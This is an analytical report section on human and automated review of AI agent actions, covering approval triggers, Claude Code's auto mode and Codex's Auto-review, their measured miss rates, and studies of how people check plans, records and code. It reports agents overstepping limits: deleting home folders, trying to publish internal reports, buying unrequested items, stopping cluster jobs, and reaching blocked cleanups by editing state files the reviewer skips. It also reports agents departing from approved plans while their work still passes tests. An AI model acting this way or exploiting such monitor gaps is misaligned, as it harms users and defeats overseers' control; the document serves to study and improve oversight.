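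Checking before the deletion at step 9 would still be worthwhile if the agent were ten times more reliable. At 99.9% reliability per step, about 0.8% of runs would reach the deletion with a mistake in one of the first eight steps. If each such mistake led to a $10,000 loss, a check just before the deletion would save up to $80 per run on average. A reviewer who caught only 15% of the mistakes would still save $12 per run, far more than the $1 a check costs. The check's value depends on how much damage the next action could do, even if someone checked recently, which is why *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends focusing attention just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse.

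## Which actions should wait for a person

The software around an agent can't work out the expected damage of every action before it runs. Designers instead use triggers, which are properties of an action that make it wait for approval. Under the five most common proposals, an action waits if it is irreversible, reaches beyond the user's own files or accounts, costs money, is new, or follows from a request that the agent isn't sure it understood. Each trigger has gaps:

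| Trigger | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Deleting the forty remote branches | Reading private messages, which changes nothing |
| Reach | Posting an internal report on a public site | Deleting the user's own unsaved work |
| Cost | Buying a $25 lounge pass | Stopping other people's jobs, which is free |
| Novelty | Contacting an unfamiliar website | Sending a regular client the wrong file |
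| Uncertainty | "Cancel my job", when no job clearly matches | A confident misreading of "old branches" |

### What the triggers catch and miss

Of the triggers for human approval, irreversibility is the most closely tied to lasting damage. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), the model had usually tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access with no review. If the agent had been required to ask before deleting anything outside the project, the request would have come in time, but the user would still have had to notice which folder the command would delete.

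A command's name doesn't always show whether its effects can be undone. In Git, a hard reset discards uncommitted changes, so it can destroy a day's work but is harmless if everything has been committed. Anthropic now gives its automated reviewer the current state of the repository before such commands. Disclosure is harder to handle because reading a private message doesn't delete or change any data. A trigger that covers disclosure has to stop the agent before it reads, so a person will be asked about many harmless reads.

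A trigger based on reach catches actions that affect other people. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Which actions the trigger catches depends on where the designer draws the boundary. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a folder in one of a user's projects while working in another. The trigger would catch this if the boundary were drawn around the current project, but not if it were drawn around all the user's files. Neither boundary would protect the user's work inside the current project.

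Cost seems easier to measure, but a limit on single purchases lets small ones through. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and $12 travel insurance that the user hadn't asked for. A $20 limit would catch only the pass, and fifty $12 purchases would cost $600 without reaching the limit. Limiting total spending would fix that, but it would not help with actions that have no price but destroy something expensive. Another agent at Anthropic tried to stop processes across about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, and had lined up deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs.

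Novelty is a useful reason to ask for approval when the user's past decisions show what is normal. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the agent needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar web domain (*Running Codex safely*). But a familiar tool can do something new and harmful, and most new things are harmless. In 50 real sessions that Li and colleagues collected from developers, 291 of 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had already permitted. Asking about each of them would have meant about six requests per session, many of them probably for acceptable actions.

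Designers also need a way to determine which actions a trigger covers. Yan built a program in which a language model reads the names and descriptions of an agent's tools and sorts the tools into categories, such as deleting or spending. When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, the program missed 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Five of ten tools chosen because they were hard to classify received different action labels when the program ran again.

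### Whether agents know when to ask

Uncertainty differs from the other triggers because it depends on the agent noticing that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 database and programming tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each task, for example by asking for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could question a simulated person, a language model that gave useful answers only to questions about those details.

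With all the details supplied, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% and 1% to 9%. This table shows how many of the gaps they asked about and how many of their questions were relevant:

| Model | Gaps found, database | Relevant questions, database | Gaps found, programming | Relevant questions, programming |
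|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. The average task has 3.8 gaps, so an agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, independently, would find them all in about 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have about a 40% chance of finding them all at least once, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. The share of gaps found is therefore a better measure of whether an agent knows when to ask. The best model still missed about four in ten gaps on database tasks and nearly two thirds on programming tasks.

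The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked and went straight to work on an assumption. Gemini asked more on database tasks, but its questions were often too broad to get an answer. To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures into one score:

score = 2 × (share of gaps found) × (share of relevant questions) / (sum of the two shares)

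An agent that asks fifty questions to find four of five gaps scores only about 15%, because 8% of its questions were relevant.

Most gaps became visible only after the work had started. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A plan that an agent writes before examining what it will work on will leave out many of the questions it should ask, so plan approval can't replace later requests.

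These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking good questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. *ClarEval* (2026), a second test of coding agents, also found that most lacked systematic skill at clarifying requests. Both tests concern missing information, but an agent may also fail to recognise that the user never permitted a command, even when it knows exactly what the command does.

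### Harmless steps with a harmful sum

All five triggers apply to one action at a time, so they can miss harm from a combination of actions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent asks to search for price information and to email a brochure, and the user, tired of prompts, permanently allows the search tool. The agent later uses the tool to search the entire home folder, compresses a sensitive file it finds there, and emails the archive to someone outside the company.

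The search changes nothing, and the compression only creates a new file on the user's own computer. The email is irreversible and leaves the company, so a strict trigger would still catch it. But the approval request would show an archive attached to an email, much like the brochure the user had already approved. The email is dangerous because of where the archive's contents came from, and that information appears three steps earlier.

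Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that labels sensitive data and keeps the label attached when an agent compresses or copies the data. The user can set a rule in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients, and ConLeash turns it into a fixed rule that also applies to labelled data. In tests on sequences of tool calls, most of them written by a language model, ConLeash blocked 341 of 356 steps that broke such rules. Some of the other 15 depended on distinctions it couldn't express, such as whether a person invited to a meeting worked for the company.

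Using all five triggers together would catch more than any one of them, but it would also stop more acceptable actions. If each trigger applied to 2% of acceptable actions, independently of the others, together they would stop 9.6%. An agent that takes 1,000 actions would then send the user about 96 needless requests. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce such requests by having a model review the actions first.

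### Tiered review in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, what happens to an action depends on its type. As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, there are three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, stop applying in this mode.
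2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can check and reverse them through version control.
3. An automated reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

The automated reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 overreaching ones show what each stage contributes:

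| | Acceptable actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harm through. If 1% of 10,000 actions are harmful, it prevents about 800 false alarms and misses about ten more harmful actions. It is worth using only if one more missed harmful action does less damage than about 77 false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way. The second stage is therefore clearly worth using when the harm would be a deleted scratch file, but not when it would be a deleted production database.

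In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite a branch's history. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one can't influence the decision. It also leaves out the results of earlier commands, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

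After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the run if it is unattended. False alarms alone would rarely trigger this rule. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 acceptable actions to collect twenty of them, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Repeated blocks therefore suggest that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer considers dangerous. But the rule can't help with the 17% that the reviewer wrongly allows, because those actions don't count as blocks and never reach the user.

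### Why the error rates differ so much

Other researchers found far higher miss rates in the same system. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that stated a goal but left the scope or risk unclear, like "clean up old branches". The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Li and colleagues replayed their 50 real sessions through auto mode and counted how often it flagged a call that went beyond the user's earlier permission.

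| Test | What counted as a miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowing one of 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Allowing an unauthorised action after a deliberately vague request | 81% |
| Li and colleagues | Allowing a call that went beyond earlier permission | 98% |

The 98% figure is the weakest evidence of harm, because Li and colleagues measured whether a call stayed within earlier permission. ConLeash was built to check that, but auto mode wasn't. The user might have accepted many of these calls, though the deletion in a second project shows that some were more serious.

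The 81% is more troubling. Ji and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because they tested a different workload. But 37% of the actions in their test never reached the automated reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing files that recorded the state of a system. In those cleanup tasks, 93% of unauthorised actions went through. A tier based on the assumption that project edits are easy to reverse doesn't work when an edit changes something outside the project.

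Of the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it blocked about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the acceptable ones, so its decisions did not separate the two. Making the reviewer stricter would have blocked more actions, but no more accurately. The reviewer lacked information about what the user had meant, which only the user could supply.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the environment. After that change, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Both critical studies appeared before Anthropic announced these improvements in August, but they deal more with an action's surroundings than with the meaning of a vague request.

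### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the closest thing to evidence about actual harm. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a reversible change to local files and 10 meant irreversible harm to an entire company. Scores of 7 or higher counted as serious, but Anthropic found a gap between the two groups at every severity level it tested.

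These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm:

| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

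The two modes are equally safe in this example, yet they produce the published gap. This would require the safety systems to flag automated sessions 2.6 times as often. That could happen if automated sessions were longer, or if the systems also flagged dangerous attempts that the reviewer had blocked. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so readers can't tell from the figures how much harm either mode causes per session.

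The comparison could also be biased against automated review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If automated sessions contain more actions, they have more opportunities for harm, and a comparison per session would understate how safe each automated action is. Users also choose their mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison makes it unlikely that automated review is much worse than manual approval in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that switching would cut serious harm by more than half.

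### How OpenAI's Codex decides what to review

Codex uses a sandbox to decide what needs review. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run commands without asking. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent must request approval for anything the sandbox doesn't allow, such as opening a new website or editing a file outside those folders. If the user has switched on Auto-review, a second agent decides most of these requests.

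Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the second agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have produced 720 requests, so the user's share fell by more than 99%. It is less clear what the seven denials prevented. In a separate test, the second agent also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if users had been right to approve them all. But some users may have approved requests without looking, so some of the disagreements may have been the users' mistakes. In another test, the second agent denied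 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. That is higher than the 83% in Anthropic's test, but synthetic and real cases may not be equally hard.

The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer receives. OpenAI's reviewer gets the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, and can look things up. This should help it judge whether a folder is really temporary, but misleading text could also influence its decision. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, Codex stops its current turn, while Claude Code switches to manual approval. A Codex user can overrule a denial for one retry of exactly the same action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

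Codex's boundary has the same kind of gap as Claude Code's second tier. An agent that deletes good work in a folder it may edit never leaves the sandbox, so nobody reviews the deletion. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises users to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve everything.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Users could also decide in advance which actions may run. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, the third group did this by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. The first group approved or refused every action, and the second answered only the requests that a model passed on to them.

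| | Every action | Model first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules answered fewer requests but blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for several comparisons. Yan had added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the results were similar without them. People in the rules group felt about as much in control as the others did.

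The model left all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so the 53.9% doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach. If the software had blocked everything the model was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions the task required.

Protection was weaker because of how participants answered requests, not because of the rules they set. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 31 were blocked by a "never" rule, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and 199 led to a request. Participants approved 133 of those requests. If they had refused requests as often as the first group, who reviewed every action, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the first group's 59.6%.

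It isn't clear why they approved so much. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people chose "never" and so received fewer requests, which would make the remaining answers look more lenient. But the group let through 60% of overreach even if we count every automatic block as a refusal, compared with 40% in the first group. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this.

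All three groups did much better than Anthropic's paid testers, perhaps partly because the session took only about 11 minutes and problems came every two or three requests. Participants had little time to get used to harmless requests. The study therefore measures how people decide when they are paying attention, and provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of safe requests.

That matters for the comparison, because a "never" rule works just as well when the user is tired. The rules group's "never" rules alone blocked 12.7% of overreach, almost as much as the 13.6% that the testers caught by reading prompts. If both of Yan's groups had been as inattentive as the testers, the group asked to approve every action would have blocked only 13.6% of overreach, while the rules group would have blocked about 24%. Rules that looked worse in a short session might do better over a long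 day, provided that some of them decide in advance without asking the user.

People may be more willing to commit to a lasting rule if it is narrower. All the attempts to access private information in Yan's study were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They had to decide about an entire category without knowing what would come up. ConLeash instead offers a rule at the moment of a request, for example to allow searches in one folder. In Li and colleagues' study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when it had such limits and in 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. This shows that people will commit to limited rules, but not that they choose good ones.

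### Handing approvals to a model

The main argument for automated review is that it improves on what it replaces. A model doesn't tire, and a person who no longer answers hundreds of routine requests can give more attention to the few that remain. Many users had already switched off the approval prompts, so even a reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions is an improvement for them. Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

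A common objection is that users can't see or control what the model decides. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often forced users to choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they could barely influence. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and they found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. Users can, however, switch off Claude Code's auto mode.

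Another objection is that a model, unlike a fixed rule, can give different answers to the same question. Michael and Roesner favour rules that software applies without a model's judgment. But somebody has to write those rules, and a rule against deleting branches applies equally to an abandoned branch and one that a colleague needs. Claude Code combines fixed rules with a model's judgment. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it applies the user's "deny" and "ask" rules first, so a model's approval can't override them.

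The engineers whom Vorwerck interviewed use automated review for most of their work but review some actions themselves. Kai Zhou at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. These are satisfied users whom Anthropic chose to feature, but the actions they review themselves match the triggers for reach and irreversibility.

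Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its own testers missed most dangerous commands. A person can be worth asking even if the model is more reliable, as long as the person's review is added to the model's and doesn't replace it. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of causing $200,000 of damage, and the automated reviewer misses 17% of such mistakes. The expected loss after its review is $340. A person who then catches only 15% of the remaining mistakes saves $51 on average, far more than a careful look costs. For an action with the same 1% chance of causing $500 of damage, that person would save about 13 cents.

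The saving would be smaller if people tend to miss the same mistakes as the model. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the commands that its reviewer allowed, and at that rate the check on the production change would still save $17. Switching a whole session to manual approval would give up the model's review and hide the important request among routine ones. An "ask" rule for a few kinds of action avoids both problems. In the branch cleanup, a rule covering deletions on the server would stop the agent once, before step 9.

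## What a reviewer has to see in order to judge

That one request comes at the right moment, but it can still fail if the user can't tell what the action will do. Suppose the agent has saved the forty branch names in a file and asks to run "xargs -a old.txt git push origin --delete". A programmer will see from the command that it deletes something from the server, but not how many branches it will delete, whose they are, or whether they hold unmerged work.

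### Showing the effect instead of the command

Sometimes even an expert can't tell what a command will do from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to remove old build files and build a program again. What it removes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can delete a folder of build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

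Wu and colleagues built a program that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives an automated reviewer a record of the effects. When a tool hid the harmful step, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with this program, compared with at least 35.3% with the six existing systems they tested. Seeing a command's effects evidently helps a model judge the command, but they did not test whether it helps people. A trial run would also reveal little about the remote deletion, because the copy has no network access and the record would show only an attempt to reach the server.

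For the branch cleanup, the software could look up the missing facts in the repository. If the other 34 branches are fully merged, the request could read:

| Part of the request | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Delete 40 branches from the shared server |
| Scope | 34 hold only work that is already in the main line; 6 hold unmerged work by one colleague (names listed) |
| Reversibility | The 34 are easy to recreate; the 6 are recoverable only if someone still has the commits |
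| Assumption | "Old branches" includes branches on the server |
| Choices | Delete the 34, delete all 40, or delete nothing on the server |

The user can answer this without reading Git output. The counts should come from the repository rather than the agent's description, because an agent that takes the six branches for abandoned work will describe them that way.

Reviewers should have more choices than a plain yes or no because a refusal can be ambiguous. After one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also recommend that requests show whether an action can be rolled back, and how. In their survey,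 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and a request that shows only a command leaves the reviewer to work out whether it fits.

These recommendations come from what developers said, not from a test of better requests. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, which used plain-language prompts and had a higher catch rate than Anthropic's, but the two also differed in other ways. Longer requests also take longer to read. At $100 an hour, ten more seconds of a reviewer's time costs about 28 cents, which is little to spend on a deletion on a shared server but adds up over hundreds of routine commands.

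### Three studies of long records

A person who returns to a finished run has the opposite problem, because the record contains far more than they want to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, which records every action and takes screenshots.

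In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked:

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
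| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it |

The agent guessed the youth price in six attempts. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them went on to get the right answer. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after looking away. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

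These results reflect a weak agent as well as weak review. The study counted only final results, so it doesn't show how many other errors people caught and corrected along the way. What counted as a good result also depended partly on the participant. One noticed a missing recipe but called the list "probably good enough".

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three kinds of hand-made summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may come from the tasks. The specification also took longest, at about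 525 seconds per task against 390 for each of the others.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. When the list of steps is sensible, a reviewer can miss a mistake in how the agent carried out one of them.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The third study, with 12 new participants, tested a display built around the specification. Ticks, question marks and crosses showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and each mark linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Every participant judged four finished runs with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong.

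| | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when the person correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. The new display saved an average of 41 seconds, and individual times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds, which gives 0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that judgements took less time with the new display. Researchers often call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgement with the new display would be faster than one with the ordinary record about two times in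 three.

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, came from people accepting more good answers, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. So the display helped people find errors sooner, but it did not help them find more errors.

The estimates are imprecise because there were so few judgements. The plausible range for the time saved includes no effect, and the range for confidence runs from almost nothing (0.01) to very large (1.88). Participants could also redo the tasks themselves in a browser, and many did, which may have reduced the differences in the results. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

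Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised people's confidence. The researchers had made the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Such a display makes the agent's claims easier to find and believe without making them more accurate. In the pizza order, a useful tick would have to be based on what was in the cart rather than what the log listed.

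### Checks that couldn't reveal the defect

People can also check carefully and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code or running it with their own examples. Effective oversight is whether they found the defect and fixed it.

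Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two. In the other two it had a silent defect, which means that it passed those tests but was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results:

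| What the code should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended a second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading, even if it is older | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
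| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In the billing task, for example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund reveals the defect, because the total should be zero and isn't. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal it. Neither does testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible check, because the code handles cancellations correctly. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In the 35 cases with revealing evidence, participants still overlooked the defect in five and recognised it but failed to fix it in four.

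Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both halves (about 92% and 91% of cases), but more of the later checks concerned the task's requirements. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because by the second half they had both practice and the results of their first three tasks. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between,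 and those 11 cases came from just six people.

The overall rate of 39% applies only to these defects, for which rates ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12. It also depends on skill, since beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. The study is more useful for showing where checks go wrong. A user who sees that all tests passed may stop checking, while the message "Tested: approved charges. Not tested: refunds" would show them what to check next. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should make clear what passing tests establish, but they did not try this.

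### Why users reject so many plans

Approving a plan calls for a different judgement, because the reviewer has no command to decipher or record to search yet. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of requests for single actions, and takes the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. It doesn't say why users rejected them, though, so the gap has several possible explanations.

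Plans are probably easier for users to judge than shell scripts, because plans describe the work in ordinary language and users know best what they want. A user who can't read a shell script can still object to the words "and remote" in a plan.

Users also see plans less often than permission prompts, so they have less reason to approve plans out of habit. But fatigue probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's testers stopped about 3.4 times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. If removing fatigue raised refusals of single actions by the same factor, they would rise from 3% to about 10%, still far below the 39% for plans.

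A plan also gives the user more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of single actions and to 3% of the decisions in a plan, and sends back any plan with at least one objection. That user would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶), without examining any decision more closely than a permission prompt.

Many rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, had 16 developers plan a new feature for a bookmark manager in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The developers asked for revisions 21 times before they accepted their 16 plans, although nobody had planted anything harmful. They made 54 separate comments and requests:

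| Subject | Number |
|---|---|
| What the software should do, how to build it, or how to test it | 20 |
| Explanations or more detail | 14 |
| How the plan was presented | 12 |
| How the agent or the session should proceed | 8 |

Some of the comments were about taste and tidiness, but more were about substance. The developers were supposed to keep revising the plan until an agent could carry it out reliably on its own, so they probably asked for more changes than usual.

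The type of work matters too. In interviews with ten other practitioners, Felder and colleagues found that people planned large, unfamiliar or sensitive work but often sent small changes straight to the agent. Plans therefore tend to cover the tasks with the most room for disagreement. Rejection rates also vary between products. Felder and colleagues cite another system whose users approved 82% of plans.

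The 39% figure shows that users are willing to send a plan back. It doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans, because nobody has counted how many of the plans were harmful or how many harmful ones users accepted. It also doesn't show that people generally read plans with care. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

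### What an approved plan leaves open

A plan leaves out anything the agent has not yet discovered. A user who approved "delete old branches, local and remote" would have clarified the request without knowing that six of the branches held unmerged work.

Agents also depart from the plans they receive. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out every accepted plan without supervision, then checked whether they followed the requirements that the developers had added. In ordinary plans, the agents followed 11 of 18 such requirements. Six of the seven they missed called for tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery. One agent built only the server side of a feature and left out the planned web and mobile parts, yet its work passed all the researchers' tests of the required behaviour.

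The same developers also used Waypoint, which produces structured plans that list assumptions and end each phase with specific checks. Agents followed 31 of the 33 requirements that developers had added to these plans. The structure may have helped, but the agents also had instructions from Waypoint to record evidence for each check, and they spent longer on the work (21.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.0). *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports, from 21,120 runs of programming agents, that periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

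Some developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of its work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. At least five relied on the plan when they reviewed the finished work, assuming that the agent had followed it. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. Participants rarely watched the agent as it ran, so they had little chance of noticing when it departed from the plan.

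This shortcut may be harmless for small tasks, which made up most of what these developers delegated. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews don't show how often the shortcut let an error through. But it becomes risky when combined with another habit. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues spent less than five minutes on a plan because a line-by-line reading of the code would follow. Another barely reviewed the code because they had already seen the plan. Either habit can work alone, but a team with both may have no careful check.

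Better presentation doesn't fully solve this. With Waypoint, developers felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, and they made more requests about the software's behaviour and about tests. Their scores on a short comprehension quiz were not significantly better, although the quiz was partly about the codebase rather than the plan. With Microsoft's new display, too, people felt more ready to decide but showed no measured gain in understanding.

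Felder and colleagues recommend that software ask for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. A plan can also specify when the agent must ask again. In the branch cleanup, the user could approve the deletion of merged branches and require the agent to list any others and ask before touching them. The agent might lose or ignore that condition, as OpenClaw did with Yue's instruction, so the software itself would have to check for unmerged work and block the deletion until the user answers.

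## How to tell whether human review works

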